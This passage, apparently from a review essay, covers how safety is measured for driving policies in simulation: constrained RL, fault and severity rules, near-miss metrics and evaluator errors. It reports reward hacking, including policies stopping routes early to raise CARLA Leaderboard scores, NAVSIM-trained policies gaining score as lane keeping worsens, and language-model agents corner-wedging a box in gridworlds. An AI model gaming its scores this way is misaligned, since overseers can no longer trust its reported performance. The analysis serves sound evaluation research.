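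In practice, most methods turn the problem back into a weighted sum, reward − λ × cost, and adjust the weight λ during training. The method in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) improves the policy quickly under the current λ and raises λ more slowly until the policy keeps to the limit d. The developer chooses d, and the algorithm searches for λ. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) points out that setting λ by hand is risky, because forbidden actions can still be worthwhile if λ is too small.

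One alternative is to find a good weight between arrival and safety once and keep it. Suppose developers can choose between a fast policy and a careful one, and will accept at most 0.02 collisions per trial.

| Town | Fast policy: reward, collisions per trial | Careful policy: reward, collisions per trial | Weight above which the careful policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100, 0.10 | 60, 0.01 | 444 |
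| Quiet | 100, 0.05 | 60, 0.005 | 889 |

With a weight of 500, the careful policy scores higher in the busy town, 55 points to 50. In the quiet town, the same weight gives the fast policy the higher score, 75 to 57.5, although its 0.05 collisions per trial are well over the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that suitable weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which developers usually don't know. A weight tuned in one simulated town therefore may not keep a policy within the limit in another.

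If the weight is right and only one policy maximises the weighted sum, the sum and the limit lead to the same policy. When several policies tie for the maximum, the sum may not identify the one that best uses the limit. In the busy town, the best way to use the whole allowance is to drive fast in one trial out of nine and carefully in the other eight, which averages exactly 0.02 collisions and a reward of 64.4. No fixed weight makes this mixture the only best choice. At a weight of 444 (strictly, 444.4), it scores the same as the fast policy, the careful policy and every other mixture of the two, and at any other weight one of the two pure policies scores highest.

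Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with a small monitoring problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. If the weights favour one region, the agent has no reason to visit the other, and if they are equal, visiting both scores no better than visiting only one. They solve this by giving the policy the current weights as an extra input and updating them while it runs, so that it switches regions when it falls behind on one.

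For driving, this second problem seems less serious than the first. A weight slightly above 444 gives the careful policy, which is within the limit and loses only 4.4 points of reward. Few people would want a car that drives dangerously on every ninth trip just because the limit allows it.

### A limit on the average is not a limit on unsafe trials

The standard constraint applies to the mean cost over many trials. Suppose the limit is 25, and 80 of 100 trials have a cost of 0 while the other 20 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 20, which is within the limit, even though a fifth of the trials went badly wrong. The mean is also 20 if every trial has a cost of 20. In that case no trial exceeds 25, but every trial contains an unsafe event.

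Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, therefore counted bad trials separately. They trained simulated cars with a limit of 25 on mean cost. They called a trial a violation if its own cost exceeded 25 and a catastrophe if it exceeded 100. On a walled racetrack with 200 barriers, where the car incurs cost by hitting barriers or walls, three of their training methods produced these results in tests:

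| Training method | Mean cost per trial | Violations | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weight (PPO-Lagrangian) | 10.7 | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, with extra feedback from an image model | 22.1 | 16.8% | 6.4% |
| Weight adjusted by a more elaborate feedback controller | 23.2 | 15.3% | 8.7% |

All three methods kept their mean cost below 25, but about one trial in seven exceeded that value. The first and last methods had nearly the same violation rate, but the last had more than four times the catastrophe rate. With only two to five training runs per method, these figures are too uncertain to rank the methods, but they do show that a mean can hide both individual violations and large differences in catastrophe rate.

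A limit on the mean cost loosely caps the share of very bad trials. If costs are never negative and average at most 25, then by Markov's inequality at most a quarter of trials can have a cost of 100 or more, but few evaluators would be satisfied with that bound.

One remedy is to change the cost function so that a trial costs 1 if it contains any unsafe event and 0 otherwise. The mean cost is then the unsafe-trial rate, so limiting the mean cost limits that rate. This ignores severity, so serious events would need a separate limit. Another remedy is to limit the high end of the cost distribution directly. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers limits on the probability that a trial's cost exceeds a threshold and on the mean cost of the worst trials. The method adds the cost so far to the policy's input and penalises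 drives that exceed the limit.

A safety function is not enough by itself either, because a car can avoid unsafe events by hardly moving. In 1,000 trials on the racetrack, none of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested completed even one of the seven stages. A low cost on that track is weak evidence of skill, because mean cost rose with distance driven across six training methods. The correlation was 0.98, although the two methods that drove furthest account for much of it.

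The same doubt applies to the paper's best result. In the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads, the image model's feedback cut the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. But with the feedback, 28.6% of trials had no cost and almost no reward, against 5.2% without it, so part of the gain may come from cars that did very little. In the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Tetteh and Fleming could raise these doubts only because they recorded reward and cost separately.

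### Hiding the safety function from training

The constrained approach still uses the cost function in training, but an evaluator can keep the safety function out of training altogether. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this with a set of test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Every world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designers wanted.

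In one world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up. The performance function, which is hidden from the agent, takes off 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, which learned to collect the reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function, as one would expect when training uses only the reward.

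*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language model agents in the same worlds. In the box world, the agents averaged 32.3 points on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden one. The 9.5-point gap suggests that they wedged the box into a corner in nearly every trial, though these trials would have looked successful judged by the visible reward alone.

However, Leike and colleagues designed the performance function to cover the goal as well as safety, and they acknowledge that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps but leaves the box in a corner scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, while an agent that stands still for the maximum of 100 steps scores −100. Hiding the function protects it from being optimised, but it has the same flaw as the rewards in the driving audit. A driving evaluator who wants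 to know whether a trial was safe needs a function with no term for progress.

### The case for a single number

There are good arguments for combining arrival and safety into one score, and the most practical is that people have to choose between policies. A developer must release one version, and a public ranking must put one policy first. If policy A arrives more often and policy B has fewer collisions, separate scores don't determine which is better.

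Expected-utility theory supports this argument. If someone's preferences between risky options are consistent in certain ways, each outcome can be assigned a single number so that the best option is the one with the highest average. One condition is that some probability makes a gamble between a better and a worse outcome exactly as good as a safe option. The indifference-point test is based on this idea. Knox and colleagues accept this framework but argue that the published weights were wrong, and they suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a safe trip is worth $20 and deaths are the only harm counted, one death cancels out the value of 580,000 trips.

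The approach is attractive because anyone can inspect that figure and object to it. The difficulty is that halving the value of a trip doubles the number of trips needed to offset a death, and passengers, pedestrians and manufacturers would not agree on the value of either. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects. They also warn that adding up weighted terms may be the wrong structure, for example if success requires both arriving and not colliding.

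Gates are one attempt to keep a single score while preventing progress from offsetting a collision. The indifference-point test shows how well they do this.

| Score | Parked car | Drive with a collision | Faultless drive | Break-even chance of a faultless drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1, completed route with one pedestrian hit | 0 | 50 | 100 | None, as the collision beats staying parked |
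| Route completion with a full collision gate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| NAVSIM's first score, clear road, at-fault collision with a car | 58 | 0 | 100 | 58% |

With a full gate on route completion, a crash no longer scores higher than a parked car, but the two score the same. A policy that crashed in 99 trials and arrived safely in one would average 1 point and rank above a car that never moved. NAVSIM's score is stricter only because it gives a stationary car points for comfort and for keeping its distance. A gate is useful for ranking policies that all drive reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

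Another answer is to rank strictly by safety first, but this puts the parked car at the top, because no amount of progress can outweigh even one extra collision. A more sensible version sets a limit on the unsafe-trial rate, excludes every policy above it and ranks the rest by completion. Of the three hypothetical policies with a 60% success rate in the first section, only policy A, which stopped safely behind the truck, would pass any limit below 40%.

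A limit on the rate of unsafe trials also has drawbacks. If the limit is 1%, no increase in arrivals can justify a rate of 1.01%, which expected-utility theorists would rightly call arbitrary. Choosing the limit is also as much a value judgement as choosing a weight. But people can understand "one unsafe trial in a hundred" and compare it with other figures, whereas a collision coefficient of 0.70 means little outside its formula.

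Evaluators who judge arrival and safety separately can still use single scores. Anyone with the completion and safety results for each trial can calculate a weighted score, a gated score or a ranking under any limit, and can change the weights later. Nobody can recover the separate results from a combined score, because a score of 50 alone doesn't show whether the car hit a pedestrian. Even someone who prefers a single weighted score therefore has reason to want the separate results published.

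The remaining objection is that a heavy collision penalty can teach a car never to move. Suppose arrival earns 100 points, a crash loses 10,000, and every trip ends in one or the other. A policy early in training that crashes in half its trials averages −4,950, so it does better by staying parked, and then it never gets the practice it needs. A policy that arrives in 99.5% of trials would average +49.5 under the same reward.

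Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously and offer two replies. Developers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained by imitation. Or they can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, provided they state the true value separately from the start. Both replies are plausible, but Knox and colleagues did not test them in their 2021 audit and listed such a test as future work.

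The objection applies only to the function used for training. A developer may have good reasons to train with a mild penalty and frequent small rewards. But no policy has to learn from the evaluator's safety function, so that function can impose as harsh a penalty as the evaluator likes and give no signal until something goes wrong.

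## How does an evaluator decide that a drive was unsafe?

A safety function reads the log of a trial and returns the unsafe events in it. Someone has to decide which events count as unsafe and where to set each limit. Collisions are the easiest to agree on. Rule breaches come next, and they have to be checked separately because a car can run a red light at an empty junction without hitting anything. Near misses are the hardest to define, because no physical event marks when a close pass becomes too close.

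### Collisions and fault

In most simulators, each road user has a bounding box, a rectangle around its outline, and nuPlan counts a collision whenever the ego vehicle's box overlaps another one. The overlap alone doesn't show who caused the collision or how bad it was, so a useful log also records what the ego vehicle hit, how fast both were moving and which side made contact. A function in Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module* finds the side by checking which edge of the ego vehicle's box has the longest overlap.

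Many evaluators then discard collisions that the policy did not cause, because recorded traffic cannot react. If the ego vehicle slows down where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind drives into it. According to *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), NAVSIM counts a collision as the ego vehicle's fault if the vehicle hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if its side hits something while the vehicle is in a junction or across more than one lane. nuPlan's rule is similar. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes an at-fault collision in nuPlan as one that the planner should have been able to prevent.

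Under NAVSIM's three cases, a collision does not count if a moving car hits the ego vehicle from behind, or if it is a side collision while the ego vehicle keeps to its lane. Most of these collisions are the other driver's fault, but the ego vehicle can cause some of them. For example, it might change lanes in front of a much faster car and be hit from behind just after straightening up. That collision does not count, because the contact is at the rear and the ego vehicle is in a single lane. A rear collision also does not count if the policy caused it by braking hard for no reason.

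The verdict also depends on constants in the evaluator's code. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents an open-source version of NAVSIM's second score. This version counts a car as stopped below 0.05 metres per second and uses an angle of 150 degrees as the limit for treating an object as behind the car. Near that limit, a difference of a few degrees can decide whether a collision counts.

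*Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* (Koopman) raises a broader objection to fault rules, arguing against trusting blame assigned by anyone with an interest in the result. In its example, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle, and the company blamed the way it was being towed, though a recall later fixed the problem. A simulator's fault rule is set in advance and is the same for every policy, but it can still hide that other cars keep hitting the car a policy drives. Logging every collision and recording fault as a label is safer, because readers can then see both the total and the at-fault count.

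### Severity

Benchmarks usually separate collisions by what the car hit, because a plain count treats scraping a bollard and striking a pedestrian as equal. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving with vision-language models, multiplies the score by 0.3 for a collision with a static object, 0.2 for a vehicle and 0 for a pedestrian.

None of these factors depends on speed, although the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car that hits a pedestrian at 10 metres per second has 25 times the energy it would have at 2 metres per second. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* lists delta-V, the change in velocity during a crash, as a measure of crash severity that does depend on speed.

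Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits something at rest, and the two move on together. If it hits a parked car of the same mass, each car's velocity changes by 5 metres per second. If it hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the car slows by only about 0.5 metres per second, but the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5. An evaluator who recorded only the ego vehicle's change in velocity (delta-V) would rank the pedestrian strike as the milder crash, so the safety function must use the delta-V of whoever was hit.

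The simplest solution is to keep separate counts of pedestrian strikes, vehicle collisions above a stated speed, and minor contacts. Adding the counts together brings back the problem of choosing weights.

### Traffic rules with a margin

Some rule breaches, such as crossing the stop line on red, are judged yes or no, while others are scored by degree. According to Song and colleagues, nuPlan gives full marks for driving less than 2 metres against the traffic within one second, half marks for 2 to 6 metres, and none beyond that. It also allows a corner of the car to go up to 0.3 metres beyond the drivable area. NAVSIM allows no excess, so a car with a corner 0.2 metres over the edge passes under nuPlan but fails under NAVSIM.

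Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules precisely. It combines comparisons of measured quantities, such as "gap ≥ 10 metres", with operators for time. G means "always", and F[0,3] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". Suppose a rule lets the ego vehicle be closer than 10 metres to the car ahead for a short time, for instance after that car cuts in, but requires it to restore the gap within three seconds:

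G (gap < 10 → F[0,3] gap ≥ 10)

The same formula gives a margin as well as a verdict. The margin for "gap ≥ 10" is the gap minus 10. F takes the largest margin in its interval, because the condition only has to hold once there. G takes the smallest over the whole drive, because its condition must hold at every moment. For this rule, the evaluator finds the largest gap in each three-second window, takes the smallest of these values and subtracts 10.

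In the two drives below, another car cuts in after the start. The gap is logged in metres once a second, and after five seconds it stays at 12 metres.

| Drive | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | +0.5 m | Pass |
| B | 14 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9.8 | 12 | −0.2 m | Fail |

The window from one to four seconds decides both results. The two drives get opposite verdicts, but their margins show that they were almost the same. Margins in different units cannot be compared directly, so an evaluator who wants a single margin for a whole rule book must decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed, which is another choice of weights.

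### Near misses and time to collision

Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stopped truck, has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

nuPlan fails a drive on this measure if the lowest value is below 0.95 seconds. NAVSIM requires more than 0.9 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the broken-down truck at 10 metres per second, brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared and stops a distance m short of it. Time to collision falls at first and rises again just before the car stops. Its lowest value is √(2m/4).

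| Distance left at standstill | Lowest time to collision | nuPlan's limit (0.95 s) | NAVSIM's limit (0.9 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 0.97 s | Pass | Pass |
| 1.7 m | 0.92 s | Fail | Pass |

The two drives differ by only 20 centimetres and neither came close to a crash, but nuPlan gives them different verdicts. *Criticality Metrics* describes another measure, the Proportion of Stopping Distance (PSD), which divides the distance to the point of conflict by the shortest distance in which the ego vehicle could stop. A value below 1 means that the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If it can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, the value stays above 2 throughout both drives. Any threshold will separate some nearly identical drives, so evaluators should store the lowest value along with the verdict.

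Time to collision misses close passes, because a car driving alongside a barrier is not on course to hit it. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) includes a test in which policies drive through a narrow gap between street barriers and a vending machine. Three policies made 42 passes without contact, but in 15 of them the car cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimetres, the space the study allows for a wing mirror. Those 15 passes still had driving scores of 86 to 97. To catch them, an evaluator needs a separate limit on sideways clearance.

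### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time to collision also misses tailgating. Two cars driving at 20 metres per second with 5 metres between them have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite, yet the second will probably crash if the first brakes hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, covers this case with a minimum distance. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes:

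minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking it is certain to apply, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the front car brakes at 8. The minimum safe distance between them is then 43 metres. If the rear car is certain to brake at 8 as well, the minimum falls to 14 metres. The formula is exact, but whether it classes ordinary following as dangerous depends on the constants the evaluator assumes.

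The rules also define a proper response. If another car cuts in and makes the distance too short, the driver behind must begin braking within the response time, at rate b or harder. A driver who does so is not to blame if a crash still happens. Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where something may be hidden from view. These rules assign fault better than checking which side of the car was hit. The policy that changed lanes in front of a much faster car would no longer escape blame, because it created the unsafe distance.

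An evaluator can combine the two methods by replacing the fixed 10 metres in the temporal-logic rule with this minimum distance. The margin then measures how many metres short of that distance a car was at its current speed.

### The planned path and the driven path

Many policies output a path for the next few seconds, then replace it with a new one long before the car reaches the end. An evaluator can judge either the plans or the path the car actually drove. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, criticise the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM for relying on the plans. HUGSIM's score, with the same abbreviations as NAVSIM's, is:

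average over the drive of [NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 7] × route completion

The main problems are in HUGSIM's terms for time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). For TTC, HUGSIM shifts the whole plan, up to 3.5 seconds long, forward by the distance the car would cover in half a second and in one second. It then checks whether any point on the shifted plan would hit something, with all the other cars frozen in place. A policy can therefore lose marks for a stretch of road it never drives. Freezing the traffic can also hide a real danger, such as a crossing car that will be in the way a second later.

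The corrected version starts from the ego vehicle's real position. It moves the ego vehicle and the other vehicles forward at their current velocities for one second, in 0.2-second steps, and records when the ego vehicle first touches another. A collision 0.4 seconds ahead scores 0.4, whereas the original term can only be 0 or 1. Xiong and colleagues also measure comfort on the driven path and fix the route-completion measure, which originally reached 100% about nine-tenths of the way along the route. They left the collision and road-edge terms unchanged.

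They needed a new version in any case, because their own policy chooses one action at a time and has no long plan to judge. They also warn that the new time-to-collision and comfort values can't be compared with the old ones. But the criticism is sound, because a safety verdict on a trial should depend on the path the car drove. A plan can cause harm only if the car follows it. Plans are still worth logging because they can reveal a fault that something else corrected, as when Bench2Drive's default controller replaces the policy's steering.

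### When the right answer is to stop

Bulat and colleagues built tests in which stopping is sometimes correct and earns credit. In one test, two parked cars narrow the road to a gap that ranges from 3.64 metres to zero across 12 variants. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide and needs 2.30 metres once mirrors and clearance on each side are included, so the eight widest gaps count as passable and the four narrowest as blocked. Software measures the gap in each variant and checks in the simulator that the objects have settled in the right places.

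Two further tests involve a left turn across oncoming traffic. The label depends on the time gap between oncoming cars, measured from recordings of the traffic. The right answer is to go if the gap is long enough to cross from a standstill with half a second to spare, and to wait if it is too short even for a car that enters the junction already rolling. Gaps in between do not count towards the result.

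For each width or time gap, the researchers measure how often a policy attempts the passage (commitment) and how often it gets through without contact (competence). Together, the two curves form a failure-boundary profile, which shows where a policy still attempts passages it can no longer get through. A curve's boundary is where it crosses one half. For the learned policy TFv6, driving between the parked cars, the commitment boundary is 2.82 metres and the competence boundary is 2.84 metres, so it mostly attempts only widths it can get through. BridgeDrive, another learned policy, attempts every width, including the closed road, but usually gets through without contact only at 2.90 metres or wider.

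A summary number, decision accuracy, compares these choices with the labels:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where passage is possible + share of stops where it is not)

A policy that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. The table gives averages over the three tests and the number of correct stops in each kind. PDM-Lite is the rule-based expert, and the PlanT 2.0 figures are for the first of three trained versions.

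| Policy | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at blocked widths | Waits for short gaps in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 79.8 | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
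| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 |

BridgeDrive never stops when parked cars block the way and has the lowest decision accuracy, but its driving score is 12 points higher than that of TF++, which always stops in that situation. BridgeDrive's lead comes from the tests with oncoming traffic, since TF++ scores higher in the parked-car test, 65.6 to 62.7. SimLingo is a clearer example of the score rewarding contact. It hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs and averaged 52.2 in them, while the three policies that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

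Decision accuracy is not a safety function either. Where passage is possible, a needless stop and a collision both count as wrong. "Contact" also covers everything from a scrape to BridgeDrive pushing a parked car up to 55 metres. Because decision accuracy combines results from passable and blocked gaps, an improvement on one can hide a decline on the other. When Bulat and colleagues retrained the whole policy of a warehouse robot, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50 because it passed every gap that was wide enough. But it stopped at none of the blocked gaps, while the original policy had stopped at all of them in one of the three tests.

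The driving results come from three tests with three runs per variant, and many of the uncertainty intervals overlap. When the researchers changed the timing margin and, separately, relabelled the widest blocked gap as passable, PDM-Lite and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest, but the order in the middle changed.

### The evaluator's own errors

A safety function can raise false alarms and miss real events. Scoring drives known to be good can reveal the false alarms. When Dauner and colleagues scored recorded human driving with NAVSIM's rules, the drivers averaged 97.0 out of 100 for staying on the drivable area and 97.9 for time to collision. Many of the low scores were evaluator errors caused by misplaced boxes around other objects or by an outline of the ego vehicle that was larger than the car. Errors on that scale can outnumber a good policy's real failures.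 If a policy leaves the road in 1% of scenes and the evaluator wrongly flags another 3%, three out of four alarms are false.

NAVSIM removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 80, which raises both averages to 100 on the training scenes. The filter also removes some scenes in which the human drove badly, and it can't detect a misplaced box that lies in the policy's path but not in the human's. Dauner and colleagues found so many false traffic-light infractions by human drivers that they left the rule out of the first version of the score, which therefore misses every real red-light violation.

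Missed events are harder to find because the results don't record them. The collision function in Woven Planet's toolkit stops at the first collision it finds, so if a car scrapes a van and then hits a cyclist, it records only the collision with the van. HUGSIM's collision term, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, checks only for contact with vehicles. An evaluator can also miss a brief contact that happens between checks. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres between half-second checks, but only 1 metre if the evaluator checks ten times a second, as NAVSIM does.

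The test scene can be faulty. In one variant of another test by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, and in one traffic variant the oncoming cars crashed into each other. The researchers excluded both variants. They also found that the expert PDM-Lite hit a vending machine in all 36 runs of a test that always left room to pass. An evaluator who relied on it to decide which roads were passable would have wrongly labelled them all blocked.

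An audit needs known bad drives as well as known good ones. The evaluator can stage a pedestrian strike at a set speed, a half-second scrape and a wheel over the kerb, then check that each one appears in the log with the right label. People should also watch a random sample of the drives that passed, since reviewing only flagged drives will never reveal an unsafe drive that was missed. They should watch recordings, because rerunning a drive may not reproduce it. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA variant five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

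## What happens when a policy is trained to maximise the score?

Reward hacking means raising a reward or score without improving the behaviour it is supposed to measure, and sometimes making that behaviour worse. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because training keeps whatever changes raise the number. This is how some policies came to wait through green lights and collect reward at the next red. Developers have also done it knowingly on the CARLA Leaderboard, by picking a strategy that suits the scoring formula.

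### Stopping early on CARLA

When the organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard announced version 2.1, they explained that participants had stopped trying to complete the routes. A policy scored higher if it drove part of the way and then made the simulation end. It could end the simulation by standing still until the software stopped the trial, and that ending carries no penalty of its own.

The version 2.0 formula shows why this worked. Suppose a policy commits infractions at a steady rate of r per kilometre, and each one multiplies its score by p. After x kilometres of a route that is L kilometres long,

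score = 100 × (x / L) × p^(rx)

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the distance at which the score peaks:

1/x − r ln(1/p) = 0, so x = 1 / (r ln(1/p))

On a 10-kilometre route, a policy that hits another vehicle every two kilometres has r = 0.5 and p = 0.60. Its score peaks at 1 / (0.5 × 0.51) = 3.9 kilometres. The last column gives the scores under version 2.1.

| Distance driven | Vehicle collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
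|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 3.9 km | about 2 | 14.4 | 16.5 |
| 6 km | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 8 km | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 10 km (finished) | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under version 2.0, stopping at 3.9 kilometres nearly doubles the score. If the collisions happen at random instead of at even intervals, the best stopping point moves to 5 kilometres and the advantage shrinks, but stopping still scores higher on average, at 18.4 against 13.5 for finishing.

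The score peaks when the car has had 1 / ln(1/p) = 1.96 collisions, whatever its collision rate. To maximise its score, a policy that averages fewer than about two collisions over the whole route should therefore finish, and a worse one should stop early. This helps explain why stopping early raised scores on version 2.0. According to *PRIBOOT* (2024), that version made the routes about ten times longer and placed hazards more densely along them. On a one-kilometre route, the policy in the example would average half a collision and would score highest by finishing.

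The collision rate in the example is realistic for the time. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the highest score on Leaderboard 2.0 is 6.8 out of 100. A car that finished its route with that score would have received penalties equivalent to about five vehicle collisions.

Early stopping can still raise a policy's score under version 2.1. The organisers concluded that it would no longer work, which is true at a steady infraction rate, but hazards are not spread evenly along a route. Suppose a car has driven 80% of its route without a fault and reaches a junction where it often hits another vehicle. If it stops, it scores 80. If it continues, it scores 100 without a collision and 58.8 with one, so stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision is above 49%. Under version 2.0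 the threshold was 50%. The new formula therefore does almost nothing to discourage early stopping when a policy or its developer can identify the hazards the policy handles badly. Stopping may well be the safe choice at such a junction, but the log then doesn't record the policy's weakness.

Version 2.1 also gives the higher score to the drive with more collisions. In the example, the car that finishes hits five vehicles and the one that stops early hits two, though both collide at the same rate per kilometre. The unsafe-trial rate instead favours stopping early. If collisions happen at random, 86% of trials that stop at 3.9 kilometres contain at least one, against 99% of finished trials, so the policy looks slightly safer without driving any differently. An evaluator therefore has to report the distance driven next to the unsafe-trial rate. *PRIBOOT* proposes a score based on infractions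 per kilometre, which a policy with a steady infraction rate could not raise by stopping early.

### CaRL: a reward built on route completion

Early stopping pays because a late infraction reduces the value of all the progress before it. For their policy CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues designed a training reward that applies penalties only to the progress the car is making at that moment:

reward at step t = percentage of the route completed in step t × soft penalties − T

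A soft penalty is a factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and falls below 1 while the car breaks it. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts a penalty T of 1 point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't collect unlimited reward by waiting at traffic lights.

The researchers compared this reward with that of Roach, an older planner whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. They trained policies with both rewards and varied the batch size, the number of driving steps that each network update averages over.

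| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of several terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With larger batches, training on the Roach reward got stuck on policies that stood still on many routes while earning high rewards for position and orientation. CaRL's reward worked worse with small batches because it gives the policy less guidance on how to drive, but it improved with large ones, which let many simulators run in parallel. After 300 million training steps, CaRL's driving score reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach reproduced with its published settings. CaRL's collision rate was 0.01 with pedestrians and 0.36 with vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach.

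Most of that improvement probably comes from the amount of training. When each reward had the batch size that suited it, the scores were only 4 points apart (38 and 34), and the Roach result varied by 7 points between training runs. The simpler reward helped mainly because it allowed training to be scaled up without collapsing.

CaRL's reward still fails the first test in the 2021 audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. At the junction in the earlier example, the car can gain 20 points by going on and lose 1 by crashing, so going on has the higher expected score unless the chance of a crash is above 95%. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that a policy early in training would not be penalised for starting to drive. The trained policy has few collisions because getting past a hazard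 safely earns the most points, but the reward gives it almost no incentive to stop when it cannot pass safely.

The reward also depends on the simulator's rules. In nuPlan, every simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Crashing after completing the route would not have reduced the car's reward, so the researchers had to add a small bonus for every moment without a serious infraction.

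One design principle was that the drive with the highest reward should also have the highest driving score. This makes sense for training, but it means the driving score can't be used to detect a fault it shares with the reward.

### What a NAVSIM score fails to register

Several recent policies go further and use the benchmark's own score as the reward. Zhu and colleagues took published policies that exist in two versions, one trained only by imitation and one trained further by reinforcement learning, and asked whether the higher scores came with better driving. They split the scoring of a plan into four steps:

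1. **Execution:** a controller and a vehicle model turn the plan into motion.
2. **Measurement:** software calculates quantities from that motion, such as the distance driven against the traffic.
3. **Subscore mapping:** each quantity becomes a mark, often just pass or fail.
4. **Aggregation:** a formula combines the marks into one score.

A difference in driving can disappear at any of these steps, and training has no reason to preserve what the score does not register.

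The loss is easiest to see when measures are combined into one score. NAVSIM's first score, PDMS, has no term for driving direction, so Zhu and colleagues shifted ordinary plans sideways into the oncoming lane without changing their speed. They found 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything PDMS counts. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic in four seconds, but their scores differed from those of the correct plans by an average of 0.002 points out of 100. If direction had been a gate, the wrong-way plans would have lost about 80 points.

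These pairs were constructed to expose the gap, but a trained policy might never use it. The table shows the results for four policies on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. Neither lane keeping nor direction counts towards PDMS.

| Policy | PDMS, before and after | Lane keeping | Driving direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.0 → 96.7 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 |
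| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.7 → 98.5 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.6 → 96.3 |

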